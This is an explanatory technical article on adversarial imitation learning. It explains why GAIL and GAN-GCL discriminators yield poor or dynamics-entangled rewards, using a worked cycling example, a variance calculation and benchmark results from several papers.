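# Reward entanglement in adversarial imitation learning, and why learned rewards fail in changed environments

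## What is adversarial imitation learning, and what does it mean for a reward to transfer?

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods for training an agent from recordings of an expert, without anyone specifying a goal. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent learns to behave in ways that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The idea comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which trained an image generator against a classifier. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied it to control tasks such as simulated walking. Some methods in the family also produce a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score. Ideally, an engineer could learn this function in one environment and use it to train an agent in another.

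### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, dynamics and a reward. For someone cycling to work, the state s is a place on the map and the action a is a turning. The dynamics T(s'|s,a) give the probability of each next state s' after that action. For example, turning onto the bridge leads to the far bank unless the bridge is shut. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one full ride. The reward r(s,a) scores each step, and for the cyclist it will be −1 for every ten minutes on the road. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Most authors also include a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, so that distant rewards count for less.

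A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Policy and dynamics together fix how likely any trajectory is, as Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, write out:

P(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The π factors belong to the agent and the T factors to the world.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the best policy afterwards. The difference between them, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is called the advantage. Suppose the cyclist reaches a junction where the bridge takes ten minutes and the ring road thirty, with no further choices and no discounting. Then Q is −1 for the bridge and −3 for the ring road, so V is −1 and the advantages are 0 and −2.

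### Soft-optimal behaviour

A perfectly optimal cyclist would take the bridge every day. Most of the theory in this field assumes a less rigid expert, one who usually takes the best action and sometimes a worse one, with bad mistakes rarer than small ones. The formal version adds a bonus for randomness to the objective: at each step the agent collects the reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices and the temperature α sets the weight of the bonus. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give the solution. With Q now counting future entropy bonuses as well as rewards,

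V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

V does the work of a normaliser here, since subtracting it makes the probabilities add up to one. Set α to 1, take logarithms, and the second line becomes

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

So the log-probability of an action is its advantage. For the cyclist, V is log(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), about −0.87. The advantages are −0.13 and −2.13, so the cyclist takes the bridge on 88% of mornings. At a temperature of 0.5, that would rise to 98%, and as α approaches zero, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal policy.

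The identity is useful because it runs backwards. An observer who has no access to the reward but counts enough rides can estimate π, take logarithms and read off the advantages. Advantages are not rewards, though. Q and V satisfy the soft Bellman equation,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')], with s' drawn from T(·|s,a)

and T sits inside it. The observer's number for the bridge therefore mixes the cyclist's dislike of long rides with the fact that this bridge happens to lead towards the office.

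Soft optimality is a modelling assumption that real experts will fit only roughly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature. It also shows that its guarantees still hold when this assumption is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

### Why learn a reward at all?

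Imitation learning means learning a task from demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. Behavioural cloning suffers from compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the policy to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and makes a larger mistake.

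More data does not necessarily fix this. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained clones to play Klask, a tabletop game with magnetic pegs, using datasets of four sizes, from 80,000 to 5 million steps of play by a trained expert policy. With more data, the clones predicted the expert's actions on held-out states more accurately (R² rose from 0.44 to 0.67), but in actual play they stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert at every dataset size. That pattern is consistent with compounding error, although Sohm and colleagues have not isolated how much of the gap comes from playing against an opponent.

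Inverse reinforcement learning goes after the reward behind the behaviour. In the maximum-entropy version it searches for the reward r that minimises

max over π of { E_π[return] + H(π) } − E_expert[return]

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and both returns use r. Since the expert's own entropy does not depend on r, this amounts to asking for a reward under which no policy does better than the expert's. Early algorithms were slow, because each adjustment of the reward called for a complete round of reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it. Ho and Ermon asked, reasonably enough, why anyone should pay that price when the learner's aim is often just to act like the expert.

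One reason to learn a reward is that circumstances change. Cloning ties a policy to the dynamics of its training environment, as Villin and colleagues point out, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to dynamics that the expert never faced. If the council closes the bridge, a policy of taking it 88% of the time stops working, but a reward for spending as little time on the road as possible still applies. Reusing a reward can also save work, because a robotics laboratory can easily change the mass or friction of the objects its robot handles, while every new demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) mentions another use for rewards, which is inferring what an agent intends. A policy alone is of little help with that.

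### The adversarial loop

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is the simplest version of this loop. Its discriminator D(s,a) takes a single state-action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Ho and Ermon train D to output high values for the learner's data, and train the learner to minimise a cost. If we reverse the labels, so that D estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert, the same algorithm runs as follows.

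1. Collect runs. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records the trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator. A gradient step raises D on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's.
3. Update the policy. The program treats −log(1 − D(s,a)) as a reward and takes one reinforcement learning step on it. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one step, because the estimated gradient is noisy.

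The loop then repeats with the new policy. Neither side trains to completion before the other updates, so the method avoids the compute-intensive inner round of reinforcement learning. The learner also acts in the environment during training, so it receives a score for the states its own mistakes lead to, which cloning does not provide.

The loop matches the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's. A policy's occupancy measure ρ(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure also reproduces the expert's policy. In its idealised form, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two measures, which is zero only when they are equal. The objective can also include an entropy bonus.

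GAIL imitates experts well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder physics tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less expert data on one task, reaching with a two-jointed arm. Although GAIL generally needed fewer demonstrations, it required about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward had.

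### What remains of GAIL's reward

Step 3 uses a reward, so it is tempting to save the discriminator when training ends and reuse it elsewhere. The trouble is what the discriminator looks like by then. Hold the learner fixed and consider a single pair (s,a). The discriminator's objective at that pair is

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

with ρ_E the expert's occupancy and ρ_π the learner's. Setting the derivative to zero gives D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), which is the result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved for adversarial training in general. A pair that the expert visits three times as often as the learner gets 0.75. Once the learner matches the expert, ρ_π equals ρ_E and every pair gets 0.5. The reward −log(1 − D) is then log 2, about 0.69, whatever the agent does. In a task of fixed length every policy earns the same return from it, and a fresh agent would have nothing to learn.

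Fu and colleagues give this as their reason for calling GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. They say it outputs 0.5 for all states and actions, which is slightly stronger than the theorem, because the derivation fixes D only at state-action pairs that the expert or the learner visits. At other pairs, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, so it can't be relied on as a reward in an altered environment, where a new agent may well visit such pairs.

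A discriminator saved halfway through training is hardly a better candidate. If it is optimal for the current learner, its reward equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), so a state-action pair scores highly when that learner visits it much less often than the expert does. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) contrasts GAIL with traditional inverse reinforcement learning because GAIL's reward is non-stationary and changes whenever the policy does. The reward guides the current policy's next update. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL does not recover the reward function.

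Real training rarely reaches the optimum, and a discriminator's output can be nearly flat for other reasons. Sohm and colleagues took a GAIL discriminator trained for Klask and varied only the distance between peg and ball. The output fell steadily as the distance grew, so the network had learned that experts stay near the ball, but it fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. This narrow range does not confirm the theorem, because the policy played badly and had clearly not matched the expert. The learner could also command speeds five times the expert's limit, so the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. Sohm and colleagues warn against treating the narrow range as the cause of the bad play.

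A good policy also doesn't prove that the discriminator's reward was good. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces part of GAIL's success to the sign of its reward. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so an agent earns more by keeping the episode going, however the discriminator classifies its actions. In a task where falling over ends the episode, this incentive alone teaches a robot to stay upright. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes the same bias and adds that even a constant reward can outperform the learned ones in some types of environment.

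Two other adversarial methods, GAN-GCL and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), do aim to learn a reusable reward. GAN-GCL classifies whole trajectories, and AIRL classifies single steps. Both include the learner's own probabilities in the discriminator's formula, so the score can still vary with behaviour when the discriminator outputs 0.5.

### The transfer test

Whether such a score is any good outside its first home is a question for experiment. The experimenter first learns a reward r̂ from demonstrations under dynamics T, then freezes it and discards the policy that came with it. A new policy trains from scratch on r̂ in an environment with different dynamics T'. Finally the experimenter scores that policy by the true reward r, which is the same in both environments and which the learner never saw. The last step matters, because a policy can collect plenty of r̂ while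 doing the task badly. Villin and colleagues express the result as a loss,

loss(r̂, T') = V*(r) − V^π̂(r)

where both values are for the environment with dynamics T', V* belongs to the best policy for r there, and π̂ is the best policy for r̂ there. Zero means perfect transfer. When they care about a whole set of possible dynamics, they take the worst loss in the set.

An engineer can instead transfer the policy itself by copying π into the new environment and running it without further training. Suppose a barrier now closes the cyclist's bridge, so that turning onto it takes ten minutes and leads back to the junction. Under the old policy, the cyclist still picks the bridge with probability 0.88 on every return to the junction, and makes 7.4 wasted trips on average before taking the ring road. Under a new soft-optimal policy, trained on the true reward in the altered town at the same temperature,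 the probability falls to 0.37 and the average to about 0.6 wasted trips. Some wasted trips remain because a soft-optimal policy still selects worse options occasionally. A perfectly learned reward could make this improvement possible, but the new policy has to be trained in the new environment, whereas a copied policy can be used at once.

Fu and colleagues made both comparisons. They moved a GAIL policy to the new environment unchanged, and they trained another policy there on the true reward to show how much was achievable. A further control is to train a new policy on r̂ under the original dynamics T, since a low score after the change means little if a policy could not learn the task from r̂ before the change.

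A learned reward may fail to train a good policy even in the original environment because the learning procedure estimated it badly, in which case the change of environment is not the cause. It may also train a good policy in the original environment and fail only in the new one because it is entangled, meaning that it has the original environment's dynamics built into it.

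## How is a reward learned from whole trajectories, and why does this learn so poorly?

Generative adversarial network guided cost learning (GAN-GCL) usually fails even in the environment where it was trained. The theoretical paper *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, and Fu and colleagues named it when they ran the first experiments with it. In theory, GAN-GCL recovers the expert's reward, but in practice it has to estimate that reward from a limited number of runs, and the estimate gets worse quickly as the runs get longer.

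### A probability for every trajectory

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can start from a probability model of the expert. Under this model, the expert produces the trajectory τ with probability

p̂(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Here c(τ) is the trajectory's total cost, the negative of its return. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over every trajectory the environment allows, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7. The cyclist's two routes have costs 1 and 3, so Z is e⁻¹ + e⁻³, or 0.418, and the probability of taking the bridge is 0.368/0.418, or 88%, as before.

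The formula is exact only for deterministic dynamics. If chance affects the next state, a trajectory's probability also contains the T factors. Those factors do not depend on the learned cost, so they cancel in every likelihood ratio, and Finn, Christiano and colleagues say the analysis stays largely the same.

Fitting the model means finding the cost function under which the demonstrations are most probable. This amounts to minimising

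E_p[c(τ)] + log Z

where p is the expert's actual distribution over trajectories. A network could shrink the first term by making every trajectory cheap, but that would raise Z. Gradient descent therefore lowers the cost of demonstrated trajectories and raises the cost of trajectories that the model currently considers likely.

Z is hard to compute because it has one term for every possible trajectory. In the cyclist example it has only two, but a commute with 20 junctions and two turnings at each has over a million, and a run of 1,000 such choices has about 10³⁰¹. Dynamic programming can compute Z exactly in small, discrete problems with known dynamics, but a robot arm meets none of these conditions.

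### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from sampled runs. Their tool is importance sampling, which estimates a large sum from a few of its terms by weighting each term according to how often the sampler picks it. If a policy produces the trajectory τ with probability q(τ), then

Z = E_q[exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)]

If the sampling policy picks the cyclist's route by tossing a fair coin, each bridge ride contributes 0.368/0.5, or 0.736, and each ring-road ride contributes 0.100. The long-run average is the correct 0.418. If the policy instead takes the ring road 99 times out of 100, each ring-road ride contributes 0.050 and each bridge ride 36.8. The long-run average is still 0.418, but a batch of 50 rides has a 60% chance of containing no bridge ride, which makes the estimate 0.050, about an eighth of the true value.

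The ideal sampler would produce each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)). Every ride would then have a weight of exactly Z, and a single ride would be enough. That sampler is the model of the expert itself, which nobody has at the start. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between two updates. One improves the cost function using the current samples. The other trains the policy to minimise

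E_q[c(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)]

which is expected cost minus entropy, the soft-optimal objective again at temperature 1. As the policy gets better at the task that the current cost describes, its samples become more useful for estimating Z.

With small batches, Finn, Levine and Abbeel also had to add the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories, because otherwise the loss frequently became unbounded. If no sampled trajectory resembles a demonstration, the network can lower the demonstrations' cost without limit while barely changing the estimate of Z. When the samples include the demonstrations, lowering their cost raises the estimate. Some earlier methods omitted the importance weights, but Finn, Levine and Abbeel show that this makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent, so more data does not correct it.

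### The discriminator with the policy filled in

GAIL's discriminator converges to ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π) for single steps. The same theorem for whole trajectories gives

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

An ordinary discriminator learns this ratio as one number, and so ends at 0.5 as GAIL's does. But the program can compute q(τ) itself, because q comes from its own policy. Finn, Christiano and colleagues therefore insert the known q(τ) into the formula and use the maximum-entropy model for p:

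D(τ) = p̂(τ) / (p̂(τ) + q(τ)), with p̂(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

The logarithm of the odds, D/(1 − D), shows what the network has to learn:

log-odds = −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ)

This is an ordinary classifier with a trainable constant, −log Z, and a known quantity, log q(τ), subtracted before the final output. Fu and colleagues merge the learned parts into a single function f(τ) = −c(τ) − log Z, which is the trajectory-level reward. When the learner matches the expert, D is still 0.5, but f(τ) now equals log q(τ), which differs from one trajectory to the next. (Whether a perfect f(τ) would also contain the training dynamics is a separate question.)

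The training loop is the same as GAIL's, except that the discriminator trains on whole trajectories and the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(τ) − log q(τ). Fu and colleagues print this reward with its sign reversed in their background discussion, but the sign is correct in their AIRL algorithm, which uses the same expression for single steps.

### Why this is inverse reinforcement learning

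Finn, Christiano and colleagues prove that training this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning. Let μ be an equal mixture of expert and learner trajectories, and let m(τ) = ½p̂(τ) + ½q(τ) be the program's estimate of that mixture's density. They prove the equivalence by showing three facts.

1. The discriminator's best value for Z is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. Setting the derivative of its loss with respect to Z to zero gives Z = E_μ[exp(−c(τ)) / m(τ)], which is the earlier estimate with samples from the mixture instead of from the policy alone.
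2. At that value of Z, the discriminator's loss and the maximum-entropy loss have the same gradient. If ∂c is the derivative of the cost with respect to the network's parameters, both gradients equal E_p[∂c] − E_μ[(p̂/m) ∂c].
3. The policy's loss is the one from guided cost learning plus a constant. Substituting D into E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] gives log Z + E_q[c(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)], and the policy has no influence on log Z.

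The second fact relies on treating m(τ) as a constant when taking the derivative, which is usual with importance weights, even though m(τ) contains the learned cost. A more serious weakness is that m(τ) uses the model p̂ in place of the expert's unknown density, so the weights are correct only once the cost is correct. The equivalence therefore supports the expected end point of training more than the updates that lead to it. *f-IRL* (2020), which proposes a rival method, argues that biased importance weights may lead GAN-GCL to optimise a different objective from the one its inventors claim.

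### How the variance grows

Finn, Christiano and colleagues warn that the importance-sampling estimate can have very high variance when the policy misses trajectories that have high probability under the model. Longer trajectories make this much worse, because each trajectory's weight is a product of one factor per step.

The following illustration is constructed, and its numbers come from no experiment. Suppose that the logarithm of each factor is normally distributed with variance 0.01, independently at every step. This means that the model and the policy typically disagree about the probability of an action by about 10%. Variances of independent terms add up, so after 1,000 steps the logarithm of the weight has variance 10. The weight itself is then log-normal, and its variance relative to its squared mean is

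e¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 22,000

A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted samples by dividing the number of samples by one plus the relative variance of their weights. By that rule, 100,000 trajectories are equivalent to about 5 equally weighted ones.

| Steps per trajectory | Variance of the log-weight | Relative variance of the weight | What 100,000 trajectories are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
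| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 90,500 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7 | 36,800 |
| 500 | 5 | 147 | 670 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 | 5 |

At 1,000 steps, about one trajectory in 1,300 holds half of the total weight. A batch's estimate of Z will be far too low if the batch misses those few trajectories, and far too high if it includes an extreme one.

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the typical disagreement is 5% instead of 10%, the 100,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 8,200. Real steps are also not independent, so errors in the same direction on neighbouring steps increase the variance, and errors that cancel reduce it. The example still shows why a policy can be close to the model at every step but sample whole trajectories poorly.

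### Why the classifier overfits

The calculation applies to samples from the policy alone. GAN-GCL also includes the demonstrations, and this puts a ceiling on the weights: p̂/m is exactly 2D(τ), so it can never exceed 2. The explosion in the table cannot happen in that form. But the same disagreement now causes trouble in the classifier, as we can see by rewriting the gradient from the second fact as

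E_p[(1 − D) ∂c] − E_q[D ∂c]

Demonstrations that already score close to 1 and learner trajectories that score close to 0 contribute almost nothing to this gradient. On long runs, most trajectories score close to 0 or 1 because small differences add up. If the same 10% disagreement per step were between the expert and the learner, the best possible classifier would be right 52% of the time on single steps and 94% of the time on 1,000-step runs. With a 20% disagreement, it would be right on 99.9% of the 1,000-step runs.

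So a learner can be almost indistinguishable from the expert at any one moment and still be easy to detect over a whole run. In the 94% case, about three of 50 demonstrations would fall on the wrong side of the boundary. On average, those three would supply half of the demonstrations' total weight in the gradient, so the learned reward would depend heavily on a few unusual runs.

Those figures are for an ideal classifier with unlimited data. A real trajectory classifier has very few examples to learn from, because 50 demonstrations give it only 50 positives. If each demonstration lasts 1,000 steps, a per-step classifier gets 50,000 positives from the same recordings, although neighbouring steps are so similar that they amount to far fewer independent examples. Negative examples are scarce too. On their longer tasks, Fu and colleagues collected 10,000 steps per policy update, or ten trajectories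 of 1,000 steps. They also kept the learner's trajectories from the previous 20 iterations, so the discriminator had perhaps 200 negatives to compare with its 50 positives.

With so few examples, a network can probably find some feature that separates the two sets, even if it is unrelated to the task, such as a slight difference in how the joints tremble. It can then push its loss towards zero just by scaling up the scores. The network therefore overfits, and its scores are right on the stored runs but need not match the true reward on the next batch.

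The known term log q(τ) adds to the difficulty. Fu and colleagues used Gaussian policies, which draw each action from a bell curve. For one action dimension, the log-density of the chosen action has a variance of ½ per step, which gives a standard deviation of about 22 over 1,000 independent steps. Two runs of the same policy can therefore differ in log q(τ) by 20 or more. f(τ) has to track these differences to within about 1 for the discriminator to give informative odds. An error that is small relative to the full range of f is enough to push D close to 0 or 1.

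Finally, a whole-run label doesn't show which step mattered. Suppose a learner rides a bike through ten junctions and takes one wrong turn. The whole ride is labelled "learner". If f(τ) is a sum of step scores, the update pushes down the scores of all ten turns with equal weight, including the nine that the expert would also have chosen. A per-step classifier is trained on examples of those nine turns from both datasets, so it scores them near 0.5 and gives a low score only to the wrong one. The trajectory classifier can eventually learn this too, because the correct turns also appear in the expert's rides and their scores get pushed back up, but it needs many more rides.

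Fu and colleagues do not say how their f(τ) combines the steps of a trajectory. They trained both state-only and state-action versions of GAN-GCL, which suggests that f is a sum of step scores. If f were an arbitrary function of the whole trajectory, the policy would have the same problem as the discriminator, because it would receive a single reward for 1,000 actions.

### The benchmark without transfer

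Fu and colleagues compared GAN-GCL, GAIL and AIRL on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, and moving a four-legged "ant", a swimmer and a two-legged "half-cheetah". The expert was a policy they had trained with TRPO on the true reward. All three methods received 50 demonstrations each and equal numbers of samples, and the environment stayed the same. The scores are the true reward averaged over 5 runs, and higher is better.

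| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, so the percentages here put the random policy at 0% and the expert at 100%. GAN-GCL reaches 83% on Pendulum, 35% on Ant, 11% on Half-Cheetah and under 1% on Swimmer, while GAIL and AIRL score at least 80% on every task. GAN-GCL did learn something on Half-Cheetah, although its raw score looks worse than random, because the random policy scores −988.4. Fu and colleagues call the method ineffective on everything except Pendulum, which seems fair for Swimmer and Half-Cheetah but a little harsh for Ant.

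AIRL also fills in the policy's probabilities, yet it succeeds. This suggests that GAN-GCL's poor results come from its use of whole trajectories, and that the filled-in density is unlikely to be the cause. However, the two methods also differed in architecture. GAN-GCL's discriminator was a two-layer network with 32 units, whereas AIRL had a linear reward term and a separate two-layer network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using whole trajectories.

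Fu and colleagues give two explanations for the poor learning: estimates from full trajectories have high variance, and a discriminator trained on trajectories "easily overfits and provides poor learning signal for the policy". Both fit the arithmetic above. But the paper doesn't report accuracy on held-out trajectories, measured variance or runs with more demonstrations, so we can't tell how much each problem contributed. The results also don't show how GAN-GCL would perform with a much larger budget.

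GAN-GCL already does badly in unchanged environments, so its low transfer scores are no evidence of entanglement.

The evidence against GAN-GCL also comes from fewer experiments than the literature might suggest. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that GAN-GCL performs poorly in practice and that classifying entire trajectories can complicate training, but it cites this same benchmark for the poor performance. *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (2023) interprets the benchmark as a test on state-action pairs and claims that nobody has tried GAN-GCL on trajectories. This conflicts with Fu and colleagues, who attribute the failure to the trajectory-level formulation.

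### Is the failure inherent?

Learning a cost from whole trajectories can work. Finn, Levine and Abbeel used guided cost learning to teach a real PR2 robot, from human demonstrations, to place a dish gently in a plate rack. But they relied on time-varying linear controllers, a constraint that kept each policy update small, and two forms of regularisation on the cost, one of them specific to tasks with a fixed beginning and end. Barde and colleagues describe the choice of controller and optimiser as a way to manage the high variance of trajectory costs.

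Barde and colleagues' own method, Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting (ASAF), is a cleaner test, because it keeps the trajectory discriminator and changes what goes into it. Where GAN-GCL has a free score f(τ), ASAF has a second policy, π̃:

D(τ) = ∏ₜ π̃(aₜ|sₜ) / (∏ₜ π̃(aₜ|sₜ) + ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ))

Here π is the policy that produced the learner's latest runs. Both policies act in the same environment, so the T factors appear in every term and cancel. The program trains π̃ to make this discriminator as accurate as possible. At the optimum, π̃ assigns the same action probabilities to trajectories as the expert does. The program therefore copies π̃ into π, collects new runs and repeats, without a reinforcement learning step.

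The full-trajectory version of ASAF quickly reached the expert's performance on classic control tasks and simple two-dimensional physics tasks, with 10 demonstrations per task. With 150 expert trajectories, it also beat GAIL and AIRL on Pommerman, a game in which the learner had to hunt down an opponent with bombs. Ten positive examples were enough on the easier tasks, so having few demonstrations can't by itself make learning fail.

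A likely reason is that ASAF's score has much less freedom than f(τ). With discrete actions, raising the probability of one action in a state lowers the probability of others, and no probability can exceed 1, so the network can't separate the two sets by raising the demonstrations' scores without limit. The gradient also reaches each action probability directly, so there is no need to infer from a single reward which of the policy's actions was good. The limit on scores is weaker for continuous actions, because a probability density can grow without bound as the bell curve narrows.

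On longer tasks, full-trajectory ASAF did clearly worse than two variants of itself, one that cuts trajectories into fixed-length windows and one that classifies single steps. Barde and colleagues ran these experiments with 25 demonstrations in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind many of these benchmarks. Half-Cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps there, and in the other tasks the length varies a lot because an episode ends when the character falls over. Barde and colleagues attribute the full version's worse results to the number of complete episodes it must collect before each update. They don't mention overfitting by the trajectory discriminator, although they found that GAIL's per-step discriminator overfitted unless they penalised large gradients.

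Shorter windows introduce a bias. The cancellation in the formula for D(τ) is exact for complete trajectories because both policies start from the same distribution of initial states. A window that begins partway through a trajectory starts from a state that the expert and the learner may reach with different frequencies, and the formula does not account for that difference. Using single steps amounts to assuming that the learner already visits each state as often as the expert does, which is false until training has succeeded. On the long tasks, shorter windows were clearly worth using despite this bias.

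However, ASAF outputs a policy whose logarithm is at best the expert's advantage under the training dynamics, so it does not fix the problems with trajectory-level rewards. Barde and colleagues leave learning robust rewards to future work. Their results suggest that classifying whole trajectories is workable on short tasks but inefficient on long ones, which is roughly what one would expect from the variance calculation.

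Recent adversarial methods for robots tend to give the discriminator short inputs. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a discriminator for robot locomotion that scores pairs of consecutive states. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) describes its discriminator as distinguishing expert trajectories from the agent's, but its formula takes a single state-action pair. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) classifies single frames of a robot arm's joint positions. These are only three papers, and someone may well have a working trajectory discriminator for control.

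A discriminator can separate the expert's behavior from the agent's too easily even when its inputs are short. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes how a discriminator of state transitions can learn early in training to reject everything the agent does, which leaves the agent with a nearly constant reward. Zhu and Wang found a similar problem with state-action pairs. Their discriminator reached about 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, and the robot's success rate was 25.4%, compared with 26.2% before training. Weakening the discriminator until its accuracy fell to between 70% and 80% did not help. The success rate rose to 68.8% in a run that used a higher learning rate for the policy and gave the discriminator only joint positions. Several settings differed between these runs, so they don't identify a single cause, but they show that near-perfect separation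 is not always the only obstacle.

Zhu and Wang's method also trains the policy on one score per episode. The discriminator scores individual frames, but the program adds those scores up over an episode, compares the total with those of other attempts at the same task, and gives every action in the episode the same credit. In the best training run, this raised the success rate from 26.2% to 76.6%. A single score per episode can evidently train a policy under favourable conditions, which here meant that each episode had only ten decisions, each iteration supplied 256 episodes, and the policy could already do the task about a quarter of the time. Zhu and Wang did not repeat the training with other random seeds.

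## What makes a reward entangled with the dynamics?

Classifying single steps removes most of the noise in GAN-GCL. But even with unlimited data, the classifier's score converges to the expert's advantage, which depends on the dynamics of the environment where the expert acted.

### What a single-step discriminator learns

Fu and colleagues first consider the plainest per-step version of GAN-GCL's discriminator:

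D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here f is an unrestricted function of state and action, and π is the learner's policy. The best possible discriminator still outputs ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), so its odds D/(1 − D) equal ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a). According to the formula, the odds also equal exp f(s,a)/π(a|s). An occupancy is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action, so the learner's π cancels and leaves

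f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

The second term raises the score of states that the expert visits more often than the learner. Once the learner matches the expert, this term is zero, and

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = A(s,a)

where the last step is the identity for a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1. Fu and colleagues get there faster, by setting D to ½ and solving for f.

The true reward does not minimise this classifier's loss. For the cyclist, it gives the bridge a score of −1, so the classifier outputs e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 0.88), which is 0.29 instead of 0.5. The ring road's score of −3 also gives 0.29. Adding 0.87 to both scores lowers the loss and turns them into the advantages −0.13 and −2.13. Many rewards would explain the cyclist's behaviour equally well, and training selects the one whose scores are log-probabilities.

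At a single junction, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their ranking. In a town with many junctions, the classifier adds γE[V(s')] − V(s), which depends on the junction and on where each road leads.

### Why a new agent copies the old one

The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment. To check this, train a new agent on r̂(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) and guess that its value is zero in every state. Then Q(s,a) is log π_E(a|s) plus γ times an average of zeros. The value that follows from it is

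V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) = log Σₐ π_E(a|s) = log 1 = 0

so the guess was right. The new agent's policy is exp(Q − V), which is π_E. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to prove that inverse reinforcement learning over log-probability rewards is the same optimisation problem as behavioural cloning.

The calculation does not depend on T, because the next state's value is zero wherever the action leads. A soft-optimal agent trained on log π_E at the same temperature therefore reproduces the old policy exactly under any dynamics with the same states and actions.

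In the town where a barrier closes the bridge, a policy trained on the advantages still tries the bridge with probability 0.88, the same as the old policy. The full round of reinforcement learning therefore reproduces a policy the engineer already had.

Without the entropy bonus, the expert's best action in each state has advantage 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. An agent that keeps taking the actions that were best in the old environment therefore collects a total reward of 0, and no policy can collect more. The old policy is thus still optimal for this reward, even if its actions now lead to completely different states.

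Fu and colleagues call the advantage "heavily entangled" because it measures each action against what the optimal policy did in the training environment.

### The definition of a disentangled reward

Fu and colleagues' Definition 5.1 makes the opposite property precise. Let π*_{r,T} be the optimal policy for reward r under dynamics T. A learned reward r'(s,a,s') is perfectly disentangled, with respect to a true reward r(s,a,s') and a set of dynamics 𝒯, when

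π*_{r',T}(a|s) = π*_{r,T}(a|s) for every T in 𝒯

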